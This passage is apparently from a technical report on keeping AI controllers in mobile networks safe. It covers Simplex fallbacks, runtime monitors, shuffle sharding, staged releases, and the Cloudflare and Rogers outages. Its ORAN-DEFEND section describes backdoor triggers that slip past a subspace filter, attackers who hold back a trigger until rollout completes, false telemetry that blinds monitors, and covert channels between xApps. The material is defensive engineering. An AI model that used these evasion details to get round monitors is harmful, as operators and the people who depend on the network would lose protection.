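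Ross and colleagues provide little evidence about the effect of provider. The models came from four providers, with at most two from each, so only three of the 21 pairs shared a provider. Each simulated market also combined a single model with traders who acted at random, so they never tested a market with different models. Kim and colleagues' much larger comparison did find that the provider matters. The effect of capability is better supported, because Kim and colleagues also found it, as did Goel and colleagues.

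Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, did vary the mix of providers. His simulated advisers manage clients' shares. Each forms its views with one of several AI models, and many also obey automatic risk rules, such as selling when prices become volatile. He measured the size of the worst five-day market falls that the advisers caused, and compared each change with a market in which one provider served about 80% of them:

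| Change | Effect on the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | no measurable change |
| Different settings for the risk rules | −52% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| Both, plus a limit on total trading when it surges | −63% |
| Strong random noise added to each adviser's views | +12% |

The models' outputs mostly moved money from one share to another, but the risk rules made many advisers sell at the same time. Using more models therefore did not change the main cause of the falls.

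Provider diversity helped when one model failed. False information fed to the dominant provider pushed the market down by as much as 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when it went to one of ten equal providers. When every provider received the false information, the market fell by about 1.2% or 1.3%, whether one provider dominated or all ten were equal.

Kohli used programmed rules instead of real language models, and a stock market differs from a radio network in many ways. But the mechanism could easily occur in a network. If five different models all read telemetry at the start of each minute and act once a cell reaches 90% of its capacity, they may move their traffic at the same time even though none of them has a flaw. Giving the groups different thresholds and reading times costs much less than buying another model, and an operator can test it in an emulator. The result for random noise suggests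 that simply adding noise to each controller's measurements could cause needless switching.

### Weaker models and more ways in

An operator's models will rarely all be equally good. If one of the five fails in 3% of months and the others in 1%, the chance of overload rises from 0.098% to 0.18%, and the chance of losing at least one group rises from 4.9% to 6.8%. Engineers who maintain five products may also know each one less well. In the example, five independent models remain safer than one until each fails in about 3.3% of months, more than three times the single model's rate. This margin is much smaller if the models are related.

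Testing also takes more work. Five models need 20 transfer tests to cover every pair in both directions, and replacing one model means repeating eight of them.

More suppliers also mean more code that an attacker might exploit. An attacker who takes over any one of five xApps may be able to alter the measurements that the other four read from their shared database, which is the trust attack the Air Force workshop warned about. Before adding a supplier, the operator should check which data its application can change and remove any write permission it doesn't need.

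## Providing a fallback that does not fail with the model

An identical spare protects well against a server losing power but poorly against a flaw in the model, because the spare has the same weights and any input that makes the running copy fail will make the spare fail too. If a model fails in 1% of months and its weights cause 95% of those failures, adding a spare lowers the rate only to about 0.95%. In 1990, AT&T's duplicate processors shut down for the same reason as the originals. To be useful, a fallback controller must not share the flaw that made the model fail.

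### The Simplex arrangement

Engineers of aircraft, drones and robots often use the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller, such as a learned policy, runs the system in normal conditions. A simpler, trusted controller serves as a backup, and a monitor switches between the two. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the simple controller doesn't have to perform as well as the complex one. It only has to keep the system within its safety limits.

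The monitor must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still rescue the system. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system safe from that state onward. A common rule is to switch before the system reaches the edge of the recoverable states, with a margin equal to the system's maximum rate of change multiplied by the time between checks.

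For example, a power-saving model has switched off the extra cells in a busy area, and the load on the remaining cell can rise by at most 4 percentage points a minute. The fallback switches the extra cells back on, which takes three minutes. It can therefore keep the load within 100% only if it starts at 88% or below. The monitor checks once a minute, and the load may rise by another 4 points before the next check, so it must switch as soon as the load exceeds 84%:

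switching point = 100 − 4 × (3 + 1) = 84

The monitor also has to determine when to return control, a step that *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) includes in its account of Simplex. If it returned control at 84%, control might switch between the two controllers every few minutes. A lower return point, perhaps 70% for ten minutes, prevents this.

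Engineers disagree about how much they must prove before a system runs. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), one approach requires extensive proof about the backup controller and the monitor, while another assumes nothing about the backup's safety. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checks during operation can replace advance proof of the backup. In one of their case studies, neural networks provably avoided collisions between F-16 aircraft even though they sometimes gave unsafe commands.

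Either kind of proof needs a reliable model of how the system can change. Physics limits how fast an aircraft can turn, but no comparable law limits how fast a crowd leaving a stadium can fill a cell. The figure of 4 points a minute would come from past records, and a cascade could exceed it. Simplex is therefore a sensible design for a mobile network, but it can't provide the guarantee there that it can for an aircraft.

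### Choosing when to switch

A load limit detects trouble only once the load has risen. A monitor can also look for signs that the model is facing conditions it never learned to handle. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared three such signs in video streaming. A learned policy called Pensieve chose the resolution of each few seconds of video, and a simple rule based on how much video the player had already stored served as the fallback. Pensieve beat the rule on networks like those in its training data, but usually did worse on unfamiliar ones. The monitor watched for one of these signs:

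- Recent data rates that differ from those in the training data.
- Disagreement about the next action among five policies that differ only in their random starting weights.
- Disagreement among five estimates of future reward, also trained from different random starts.

Preliminary results supported switching to the fallback, but disagreement among the policies was a much worse indicator of when to switch than the others. Policies trained alike can presumably make the same mistake with equal confidence. An operator who runs several versions of one model and waits for them to disagree may therefore get no warning of a shared weakness.

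Every monitor also raises false alarms. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of ordinary readings, and each of the 100 controllers in the example network takes a reading every second. The network would average one false alarm a second. Rotman and colleagues reduced false alarms by requiring several alarms in a row, three for unfamiliar data rates. If readings were independent, three in a row would occur by chance once in a million readings, or about nine times a day across the network. Successive readings are usually similar, so the real number would be higher. The rule also lets a faulty controller act up to three times before the fallback takes over.

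A false alarm at one site does little harm, since the fallback is usually only less efficient than the model. But all the sites may run the same monitor, and a harmless event such as New Year's Eve could then set off every alarm at once. An attacker who can't mislead the model might also trigger the monitors to force the network onto its weaker fallback.

A monitor can also learn to recognise attacks rather than general signs of unfamiliar conditions. In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) built defences of this kind for 20 simulated controllers of robots, vehicles and aircraft. They searched for small disturbances that led to an unsafe state, trained a detector on the results, and trained a second policy to take over whenever the detector flagged an attack. The defence succeeded in 82.6% to 100% of cases, depending on the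 controller. However, the second policy was rewarded partly for reaching states that the detector classified as safe. Errors in the detector could therefore carry over to the fallback, which should avoid such shared flaws.

### When the monitor reads the same false data

In a typical Simplex design, such as the one in *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018), both controllers receive the same sensor data. The design can therefore handle a faulty complex controller, but not false data. Suppose an attacker makes telemetry collector 2 report 20% load for cells that are at 95%. The learned model switches off their extra cells, and the monitor does not intervene because it also reads 20%. Even if someone activates the fallback by hand, a rule such as "below 30%, switch off the extra cells" would still switch them off.

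The monitor therefore needs at least one measurement that reaches it by another route. It could use the base station's count of rejected connection requests, reports from neighbouring cells, or test calls from a few phones the operator has placed around the network. These measurements show whether customers are getting service and are harder to fake through one collector. Xing and Lin similarly recommend checking conclusions with different, independent mechanisms.

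*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex keeps a system safe only if the simple controller and the monitor run in every control cycle, so an operating-system fault that crashes either one removes the protection. If the monitors and fallbacks of the 80 controllers on runtime X 5.2 also use that runtime, one runtime crash can stop the model, monitor and fallback at all 80 sites. A small program on each base station could protect against this by applying safe settings whenever the monitor's regular signal stops.

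### Comparing the fallbacks

| Fallback | Survives a faulty update? | Survives a weakness in the base model? | Survives false telemetry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second copy of the current model | No | No | No |
| Last good version of the model | Yes | No, if it has the same base | No |
| Rule-based controller | Yes | Yes | Only if it reads a separate source |
| Frozen settings | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they date from before the fault |
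| Limits on actions | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage, if the limits don't depend on telemetry |
| Vote among three models | Yes, if it affects only one | Yes, if only one has it | No, if all three read it |

The last good version of the model is the easiest fallback to keep ready and usually performs best, but it helps only against faults introduced by a later update.

A rule-based controller avoids weaknesses in learned weights, but it may suit the network less well each year as engineers add cells and traffic grows. Running it regularly in a few areas would show whether it still works.

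Frozen settings need no further decisions, so the operator has to choose them carefully. The latest settings may be the harmful ones. Settings from 4 a.m., with the extra cells off, would provide too little capacity by 8 a.m. For a power-saving controller, a better fallback is to switch every cell on. This wastes electricity, but it adds capacity and works without telemetry.

Limits on actions always apply, so they don't depend on a monitor noticing a fault. The operator should set them for the case in which every controller takes the worst permitted action at once. In the example, each area has a capacity of 1.25 and carries 1 unit of traffic. If each controller can cut its area's capacity by at most 20% in total, every area can still carry its traffic when all 100 controllers make the maximum cut together. A 25% limit would leave a capacity of only 0.94, so the whole network would overload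 without any controller exceeding its limit. The limit must apply to the total reduction, because a limit on each step would allow many small cuts to add up.

Having several models vote removes the delay of switching to a fallback, but which models vote matters more than how many. If the models from suppliers A, B and D vote, a weakness that A's and B's models inherited from M can produce two wrong votes out of three. If E's model replaces B's, that weakness can produce only one wrong vote.

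### Filtering out a trigger with ORAN-DEFEND

An operator can also keep using a suspect model and clean its input. Uddin and colleagues, who planted backdoors in a small xApp, designed the ORAN-DEFEND filter for buyers who can neither inspect nor retrain a policy. It relies on how a network's measurements normally vary together. For example, when a phone's signal weakens, its data rate falls and its error rate rises.

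Each input to the xApp is a window of measurements over 20 time steps, which the filter treats as a list of 160 numbers. Before deployment, the operator runs the xApp in a test cell that no attacker can reach and records clean windows, 2,048 of them in the main experiment. The operator subtracts the average window μ from each and applies singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. Uddin and colleagues kept the 20 strongest directions. These form the normal subspace, the set of patterns that clean windows mostly follow.

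In service, the filter replaces each window s with the nearest point in that subspace:

ŝ = μ + UUᵀ(s − μ)

where the columns of U are the 20 directions. The policy receives ŝ instead of s. The filter also measures the distance between them, ρ = ‖s − ŝ‖, and raises an alarm if it exceeds the value that 99% of clean windows stay below. About one clean window in 100 therefore causes a false alarm. The calculation takes only two small matrix multiplications per step, which should suit an xApp's time limit.

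An example with two measurements shows how this can remove one trigger but miss another. Suppose data rate and signal quality normally rise and fall by equal amounts, so clean readings lie on the diagonal line through (1, 1) and (3, 3). A trigger that adds 1 to the data rate and subtracts 1 from the signal quality turns (3, 3) into (4, 2). The nearest point on the line is (3, 3), so the filter restores the original reading. But a trigger that subtracts 2 from both measurements turns (3, 3) into (1, 1), which is also on the line. The filter leaves it unchanged and raises no alarm, because (1, 1) is a normal reading on a day with poor signal.

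Uddin and colleagues measured recovery as the share of lost performance that the filter restored:

recovery = (score with filter − score under attack) / (normal score − score under attack)

When the trigger lay entirely outside the normal subspace, recovery was 100% for all four kinds of backdoor, and the filter prevented at least 99.5% of the harmful actions. The alarm also separated triggered windows from clean ones almost perfectly.

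They then used triggers that altered the measurements more naturally, lowering data rates and adding errors, as poor radio conditions do. They also tested an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce clean windows and can follow both straight and curved patterns.

| Backdoor method | Part of trigger outside the subspace | Recovery with the filter | Recovery with an autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
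| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

For the three triggers that the filter could not remove, its alarm was little better than guessing. A small classifier using relations between the measurements separated all the triggered windows from the clean ones, but it learned from examples of both, which an operator facing an unknown backdoor wouldn't have.

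The 100% result is weaker than it appears. Uddin and colleagues first removed the part of each trigger that lay inside the normal subspace, so the filter was mathematically guaranteed to remove the rest. A real attacker would have no reason to restrict a trigger this way. The xApp also had only two actions, and maintaining service was always the right one, so a controller that always maintained service would presumably have scored about as well. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a policy can still make fine-grained decisions on filtered input. In a real emergency, the filter might also remove the measurements that show something unusual is happening.

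The recordings the filter learns from must also be free of triggers. In one test, triggered windows made up 10% of the recordings, and the filter learned to treat the trigger as normal, so recovery from the natural-looking BadRL trigger fell from 99.9% to zero.

A trigger can also develop over tens or hundreds of steps, longer than the window. To find such triggers, *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searches a simulator for sequences of events that make the policy fail. If one of the sequences it found begins in service, the method plans a different action. In simulated open radio networks, it raised the detection rate for well-hidden triggers by more than 61.4 percentage points. The operator needs a simulator, and a sequence that the search misses will still make the policy fail.

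ORAN-DEFEND has low enough overhead to add as one layer of defense, but it should not replace a fallback. An operator that installs the same filter everywhere should also list it in the inventory as another shared item.

### Separating suggestions from actions

A foundation model, a large model trained on broad data for many uses, is especially hard to check in full. In the division of work that Ghassemi and colleagues propose, it therefore only suggests goals to small agents that engineers can test separately. Each suggestion passes through several checks:

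1. The model turns the operator's request into a structured goal, with limits such as a maximum transmission power or a hospital whose service must not suffer.
2. An ordinary program rejects any value outside the permitted range.
3. A digital twin, a simplified simulation of the network, tests the command. If the test can't finish in time, the system uses a safe fallback.
4. The small agent accepts the goal or rejects it, for example because it can't act as often as the goal requires.

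One proposed system responds in stages when an agent's data drift away from its training data. It first adjusts how it scales the agent's inputs, then briefly retrains the agent, then replaces it with another registered model, or uses fixed rules if no replacement exists. Before replacing the agent, an operator should check the inventory, because the best-matching model may well have the same base as the one that failed.

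Ghassemi and colleagues ran parts of this design on one workstation. The language model usually took less than a second to break down a request and choose agents, and the test in the digital twin took 85 milliseconds. These times are short enough for decisions about goals but too long for the quickest xApps, whose actions never pass through the twin. The range checks rejected goals with forbidden values, and simulated drift triggered the planned responses. But the agents and their registry were emulated, and the experiment included no live traffic or equipment from different suppliers.

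The checks work best against obvious errors, such as an impossible power level. A goal can have permitted values and still be wrong for the day's traffic, and a digital twin that receives false telemetry will test the goal against the wrong conditions. The small agents also need their own protection, since they may be copies of one learned policy.

### When all 100 controllers switch at once

A fallback that is safe at one site may not be safe when every site uses it at once. Suppose each area in the example network has a capacity of 1.25 under its learned controller and 0.9 under the fallback, which balances traffic less well. An area with too much traffic turns away only the excess, which moves to areas with room. The network has to carry 100 units of traffic.

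| Situation | Total capacity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in M stops controllers 1–60, with no fallback | 50 | overload |
| All 60 switch to a working fallback | 104 | holds |
| Controllers 21–60 switch, but 1–20 fall back to A 3.0, which has the same flaw | 86 | overload |
| All 100 switch | 90 | overload |

Switching the 60 affected controllers to their fallbacks keeps the network running, but switching the 40 healthy ones as well, as a precaution or because of a false alarm, overloads it. The network also overloads if supplier A's controllers have only an older version of the flawed model to fall back on, even if every other fallback works.

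If c is an area's capacity under the fallback, the number of controllers that can switch at once is

k ≤ 25 / (1.25 − c)

The limit is 71 controllers for c = 0.9 and 33 for c = 0.5. For c = 0, when the fallback carries nothing, it is 20, the same as for an outright failure. All 100 can switch only if c is at least 1. At night, however, when the network might carry 70 units, a fallback with a total capacity of 90 is more than enough.

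When a fault threatens all 100 controllers, as an error in feature file F could, it is still right to switch them all to the fallback. The network can then carry 90 units instead of none, provided the fallback rejects excess connections before they overload the equipment. Otherwise, every area could still fail.

With the invented figures used earlier, shared faults cause an outage about once every 49 years. A monitor whose false alarms moved all 100 controllers to the fallback in one busy hour a year would cause overloads far more often. Monitors should therefore switch only the controllers that depend on the suspect item, and require stronger evidence before switching more than 71 at a busy time. The remaining controllers can keep running under their action limits while engineers investigate.

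### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems classed as high-risk to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults (European Commission, *Article 15*). Developers may achieve this through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans", so the article allows a fallback controller but doesn't require one. The Act's explanatory Recital 75 describes a fail-safe plan as a mechanism that safely interrupts a system when it meets certain anomalies or leaves set boundaries (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 75*). Article 15 also calls for measures, where appropriate, against poisoned data, poisoned pretrained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. It does not mention the risk that a backup shares the flaw of the system it replaces.

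Most network controllers probably fall outside these rules. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the European Commission's draft guidelines, lists three conditions for an infrastructure system to count as high-risk. It must be a safety component, it must be used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure or another listed sector, and its user must be an organisation that the authorities have designated as critical. The draft defines a safety component narrowly, as something that directly protects infrastructure from risks of physical harm or property damage. The Commission's examples include a fire-alarm system in a cloud computing centre but exclude AI systems that optimise a network or predict its load, because these have no direct safety function.

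Traffic steering and power saving fit the description of network optimisation, although a failure could leave people unable to make emergency calls. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply to critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that Cooley (2026) dates to 27 July 2026 postponed them. Systems already in use by December 2027 are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. An October 2026 update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems has appeared. It covers quality management,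 so developers still have no harmonised standard for the robustness that Article 15 requires.

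## Isolating groups of controllers and releasing changes in stages

A fallback limits the damage after a controller fails. An operator can also limit how many controllers a fault reaches by dividing them into isolation groups and by sending each change to a few controllers before the rest. An isolation group is a set of controllers separated from the others so that a fault inside it doesn't spread. Isolation can help even when every group runs the same model, because many faults arrive through an update, a data source or a stolen password.

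### What each group needs for itself

Suppose the operator divides the example network into five groups of 20, spaced so that the network survives the loss of any one group. But the division works only if the groups have separate versions of five things:

- Telemetry. If two groups read the same collector, one false data stream can mislead 40 controllers.
- Update channel. Server U in the inventory supplies 80 controllers, so one bad file on it can reach four groups.
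- Credentials. If one administrator's password opens all five groups, whoever steals it can change all 100 controllers.
- Training updates. Federated averaging across the whole network carries a poisoned update from one group into the weights of the others. Each group can average only its own members' models instead, but then it learns from 20 sites rather than 100.
- Management access, meaning the connections and tools with which engineers inspect and repair controllers. If these all depend on one network, its failure leaves every group without repair.

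Separate passwords and publishing rights are a sensible place to start because they cost little, while separate collectors and management links cost more. Spacing each group's controllers apart puts neighbouring areas in different groups, but those areas still have to exchange load figures to hand over phones. The operator can let a few simple values cross between groups, such as a load between 0 and 100%, and block everything else. This would stop malformed files and commands, though a false load figure could still get through.

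Controllers that are designed to be isolated may not be fully isolated in the software. In *Covert Communication Channels in the O-RAN SC Near-Real Time RIC* (2026), Balint, Thimmaraju and Schmid found that isolation between xApps was incomplete in a reference implementation of the near-real-time platform.

### Shuffle sharding

When controllers run on central servers that each handle many areas, the operator also has to decide which areas depend on which servers. Amazon Web Services' *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* describes a method the company developed for a similar problem, in which one customer's traffic could disable servers that other customers needed.

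If any of eight servers, which AWS calls workers, can handle any customer, a request that crashes one worker may move to the next and crash that too, until all eight have failed. Ordinary sharding divides the workers into four fixed pairs and assigns each customer to one pair. A customer whose requests crash workers can then disable only its own pair, but a quarter of all customers depend on that pair.

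Shuffle sharding uses every possible pair. Eight workers give

(8 × 7) / 2 = 28

combinations. Suppose a harmful customer disables workers 1 and 4. Of the 28 pairs, only one consists of both those workers. Another 12 contain one of them, and 15 contain neither. If customers are spread evenly over the pairs, about 1 in 28 loses both workers. Customers with one working server can continue, provided that their software tries the second worker when the first doesn't answer.

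With more workers, the overlap becomes very small. Grafana's *Configure shuffle sharding*, the manual for a monitoring product, gives an example in which each customer uses four of 50 partitions. There are about 230,000 possible combinations, and two randomly chosen customers have a 71% chance of sharing no partitions. AWS's DNS service assigns each customer domain four of 2,048 virtual servers, and no two domains share more than two.

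Suppose that eight central servers run the power-saving model for the 100 areas of the example network, and that malformed telemetry from one area crashes any server that reads it. If the servers are split into four fixed pairs, each pair serves 25 areas, so all 25 lose both their servers, which is enough to overload the network. If the areas are spread across all 28 possible pairs, each pair serves three or four areas, so at most four lose both servers.

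The servers need spare capacity for this to work. When two of the eight fail, each of the other six takes over work from the pairs that lost one member, which raises its workload by 2/7, or about 29%. Servers with only 25% headroom would overload, and the fault would spread.

Shuffle sharding limits the damage when one customer introduces a fault, but not when every worker has the same weakness and the harmful input reaches them all. The bad feature file in Cloudflare's November 2025 outage went to every machine, so assigning customers differently would not have helped. In the example, an attacker who can write to a shared telemetry collector can send the same misleading measurements through many areas at once. Four areas are enough to disable all eight servers if no two of those areas share a server.

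Using different models can close part of this gap. If servers 1 to 4 run one model and servers 5 to 8 run an unrelated one, the operator can give each area one server of each kind. This allows only 16 possible pairs, but if a weakness in one model disables all four of its servers, every area still has a working server. The remaining four must do the work of eight, so each server needs spare capacity equal to its normal load.

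### One change and 100 controllers

A staged release applies a change to a small part of the network first and extends it further only if health measures stay within acceptable limits. *Scaling with safety*, by Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues, explains how Cloudflare does this for software. Each team chooses a measure, such as the share of requests that returned an error in the last ten minutes, and a limit, such as 0.1%. A program divides the machines into slices and installs the new version on one slice after another. If the measure gets worse where the new version is running, the program restores the old one. The engineers also replay measurements from past incidents to see how quickly the program would have reacted.

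Suppose the operator of the example network releases a new model to 1, 5, 25 and then all 100 controllers, and watches each stage for a day. The third column of the table is for a fault that stops every controller running the new model. The last column is for a milder fault that gives each of those controllers an independent 2% chance of failing each day.

| Controllers with the new model | Load on each other area if they all fail | Outcome if they all fail | Chance that a day's watch reveals the milder fault |
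|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | holds | 2% |
| 5 | 1.05 | holds | 10% |
| 25 | 1.33 | overload | 40% |
| 100 | no other areas | total loss | 87% |

The third stage is too large for this network, which can lose only 20 areas. A stage of 15 would be safer because it would leave room for a few unrelated failures. The first 15 areas should also be far apart, since losing two neighbouring areas can start a cascade.

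Once more than 20 controllers run the new model, a fault that stops them all at once will bring down the network, even if the operator added the last ones one at a time. The operator therefore needs its strongest evidence that the model is safe before the total passes 20. Later steps are still useful for finding faults that depend on local conditions, such as an unusual antenna.

One healthy controller is weak evidence that the milder fault is absent. To have a 95% chance of seeing that fault, an operator would have to watch a single controller for about five months, or 25 controllers for six days.

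Adding controllers to a stage doesn't help detect a fault triggered by a condition that affects them all at once. Suppose the new model fails only in a kind of weather that covers the whole region on 2% of days. Each day, the chance of seeing the fault is 2%, however many controllers are running the model. If the first three stages last a day each, there is a 94% chance that the fault passes through them unnoticed. After full release, the first day of such weather then stops all 100 controllers. Operators can catch such faults earlier by watching each stage for longer and by replaying recordings of rare conditions before the first stage.

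The choice of health measure matters as much as the size of the stages. If one controller serves 1% of users and causes errors for 5% of them, the network-wide error rate rises by only 0.05 percentage points, which would not trip a limit of 0.1%. The operator should therefore compare areas that have the new model with similar areas that don't. It should also monitor neighbouring areas, because a power-saving model that switches off too many cells may overload the cells nearby while its own area appears normal.

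Not all faults produce error pages. In November 2025, for example, Cloudflare's older proxy kept running with the wrong bot scores. Refused connections and data rates are better measures of how well a network controller is working than whether its software is running.

### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

Cloudflare already released software in stages when the November outage occurred, but it sent configuration changes everywhere at once. It had another outage of the same kind before it could fix this (Cloudflare, 2025).

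Cloudflare engineers were protecting customers against a newly published flaw in React, a widely used set of tools for building websites. The flaw let attackers run their own code on a server, and according to TechInformed, the React team gave it the highest possible severity score, 10.0. To provide the protection, Cloudflare's proxy had to hold more of each incoming request in memory for inspection, and the engineers released that change gradually. They then noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger amount. Customers' traffic did not depend on the tool, so the engineers switched it off through the global configuration system, which reaches every server within seconds.

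This second change exposed an error that had been in the older proxy's code for years. The engineers had often used the same emergency switch to disable malfunctioning rules, but never on a rule of this type. The code skipped the rule as intended and then tried to read a result that didn't exist.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | The change goes out and errors begin |
| 08:48 | It has reached the whole network |
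| 08:50 | Automatic alarms go off |
| 09:11 | Engineers reverse the change |
| 09:12 | Service is normal |

The alarms took only three minutes to go off, but the change had reached every server two minutes earlier. If the first stage had covered 1% of servers for ten minutes, the same alarms would have gone off while the other 99% were still unaffected.

The December outage hit customers who were on the older proxy and used a particular set of rules. They accounted for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare served. The newer proxy, written in a different programming language, did not have the error, so having two versions limited the damage. Neither version was consistently safer, since the newer proxy had crashed in November.

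### The reforms of December 2025 to May 2026

Two weeks later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a programme that took priority over the company's other work. Configuration changes would go through the same health-checked stages as software. Engineers would review what each service did when another service failed or sent it invalid data. They would also make sure they could still reach their repair tools during an outage.

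The programme caused an outage before it was finished. On 20 February 2026, engineers introduced an automatic task to remove blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to announce, a risky job previously done by hand. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, trace the fault to a request that should have returned only the blocks awaiting removal. The request lacked a value, so the server returned every block, and the task began deleting them all. An engineer stopped the task after 50 minutes, when it had removed about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks.

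Three quarters of the blocks survived because the task worked through the list gradually. It was not a staged release, because no health check controlled the task and it would have continued to the end of the list. The tests had covered the steps a customer would take, but not a task that changed customers' data on its own. Many customers could restore their own addresses, but about 300 blocks had also lost their settings, and engineers restored the last of these about five hours after the first loss.

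Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out that work meant to improve reliability contributed to the incident. That is a good reason to release safety tools as cautiously as any other change, though it doesn't justify keeping the manual job. Tuber and Trumic also describe a planned circuit breaker, which would stop any process that changes too much too quickly. A network operator could halt a release or a controller in the same way if it were switching off cells much faster than usual.

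In May 2026 Cloudflare reported that the programme was complete. The programme's main product is Snapstone, a system that packages a configuration change, releases it gradually, monitors health measures and reverses the change if they worsen. Teams can use it for any kind of configuration, including data files like the one that failed in November.

If a machine now receives a file it can't read, it keeps using the last good one. If it has no good file, it either lets traffic through with reduced protection or blocks it, depending on which Cloudflare judged less harmful for that service. The company expects a repeat of November's change to affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detects it. That is plausible for a file that causes crashes, but detecting a readable file with wrong contents would depend entirely on the health measures.

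Cloudflare has also begun running separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. The service that runs customers' own programs has one copy only for non-paying customers. New versions go to that copy first and reach the most critical groups later and more slowly. The service had more than 50 releases in one week, so several were often rolling out at the same time.

A network operator could release a change first in areas where a failure would do little harm, and leave areas around hospitals until last. But quiet areas are a poor test of a model that has to manage busy ones, so the early stages should include at least one busy area whose neighbours have plenty of spare capacity.

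These reforms also create new shared dependencies to inventory. A fault in Snapstone could affect every change that passes through it. AI reviewers now check all of Cloudflare's code against written rules, such as a ban on the command that crashed the proxy in November. These reviewers may all overlook the same kind of mistake.

### When a fix can't wait

Gradual release delays changes even when nothing goes wrong. In an account of its configuration tools, Cloudflare notes that every halt blocks other changes until a person has found the cause. Some changes are also too urgent for a slow release. Cloudflare updated its bot-detection file every five minutes, and taking three days to release each update would have defeated the purpose.

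Suppose an attack on the example network is disabling one more controller every two hours, and the operator has a fix. If the operator waits a day after each of the first three stages, the fix reaches everyone after 72 hours. By then the attack could have disabled as many as 36 controllers, which is over the limit of 20. With waits of one hour, the release takes three hours, and the attack disables one or two more controllers in that time. Sending the fix everywhere immediately would prevent those losses too. But if one urgent fix in 100 has a fault that stops every controller, the operator would be accepting a 1% chance of losing the whole network to save one or two controllers.

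Shortening the stages is therefore usually better than skipping them. An hour is enough to find faults like those of November and December, which appeared within minutes. In the December outage, the company released the urgent protection gradually, but a secondary change that seemed harmless caused the failure. The company has since concluded that near-instant release is useful but rarely necessary.

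It makes sense to keep a fast channel for returning controllers to their previous version, even if the operator releases new versions in stages. Every controller has already run its previous version, so the operator knows more about that version than about a new fix. In December, Cloudflare used its fast channel to reverse the faulty change as quickly as the channel had spread it, within a minute. A fast rollback is suitable only if nothing else has changed that the old version can't handle.

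Releasing several changes in quick succession saves time but makes faults harder to trace. If version 8 is on 25 controllers and version 9 on five of them when connections start to fail, engineers must work out which version to withdraw.

### Weaknesses that pass every stage

Staged release finds faults that appear during monitoring. A dormant backdoor passes every stage because the attacker can withhold the trigger until the release is complete. An undiscovered evasion weakness also passes every stage. In both cases, all 100 controllers end up exposed, as they would if the operator had installed the model everywhere on the first day.

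Longer stages don't help against an attacker who can wait. Running attack tests and searching for triggers before the first stage is more useful, because neither method depends on the weakness appearing on its own during the release.

The operator could also stop the release partway and keep the five isolation groups on five successive versions of the model. A backdoor added in the newest version would then reach only 20 controllers at first. This would give the operator more time to find it, unless the attacker waits to use it until several groups have moved to affected versions. Using successive versions would not protect against a weakness that all five inherited from one base model. With a new version every month, the last group would run a model four months old, without the latest defences. The operator would also have to apply urgent fixes to each of the five versions separately.

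### The Rogers outage and access for repair

Isolation and rollback are useless if engineers can't reach the equipment. In July 2022, engineers at Rogers, one of Canada's largest operators, lost that access during an outage that cut off mobile, home internet and business services for more than 12 million customers for about a day. The outage also disrupted electronic payments and many emergency calls. The official review, *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), which the consultancy Xona Partners wrote for Canada's telecommunications regulator, the CRTC, found causes in the network's design and in how Rogers managed changes.

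At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July, staff tidying up settings deleted a filter on some distribution routers, which connect the outer parts of the network to its core. Without the filter, these routers flooded the core routers with information about internet routes. The core routers had no limit on how much they would accept, and within 15 minutes they could no longer carry traffic. The outage involved no learned model, but it shows what happens when repair tools depend on the system that has failed.

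Engineers normally reached the routers through a management network, which ran over the core. When the core failed, remote staff lost access to the equipment and its error logs, and Rogers had to send people to the sites. Most staff also used Rogers phones and internet connections, so they had trouble reaching one another. About five hours into the outage, the company was sending out SIM cards from competing operators.

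Engineers at Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause. The company had made several changes that night, and they first concentrated on the core routers, where the failure was visible, instead of the distribution routers that had caused it. Recovery went more smoothly once they knew the cause. They let phones back onto the network gradually to avoid a surge, a precaution they had learned from an outage in 2021.

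Rogers had divided its network into regions, but in its review, Xona Partners found that the nature of the failure limited how much this helped. The mobile and fixed networks were not independent either, because they shared a core. Rogers later decided to build a separate core for mobile service at a cost of 261 million Canadian dollars. The review notes that the benefit of this separation depends on Rogers not making the same harmful change to both cores at once.

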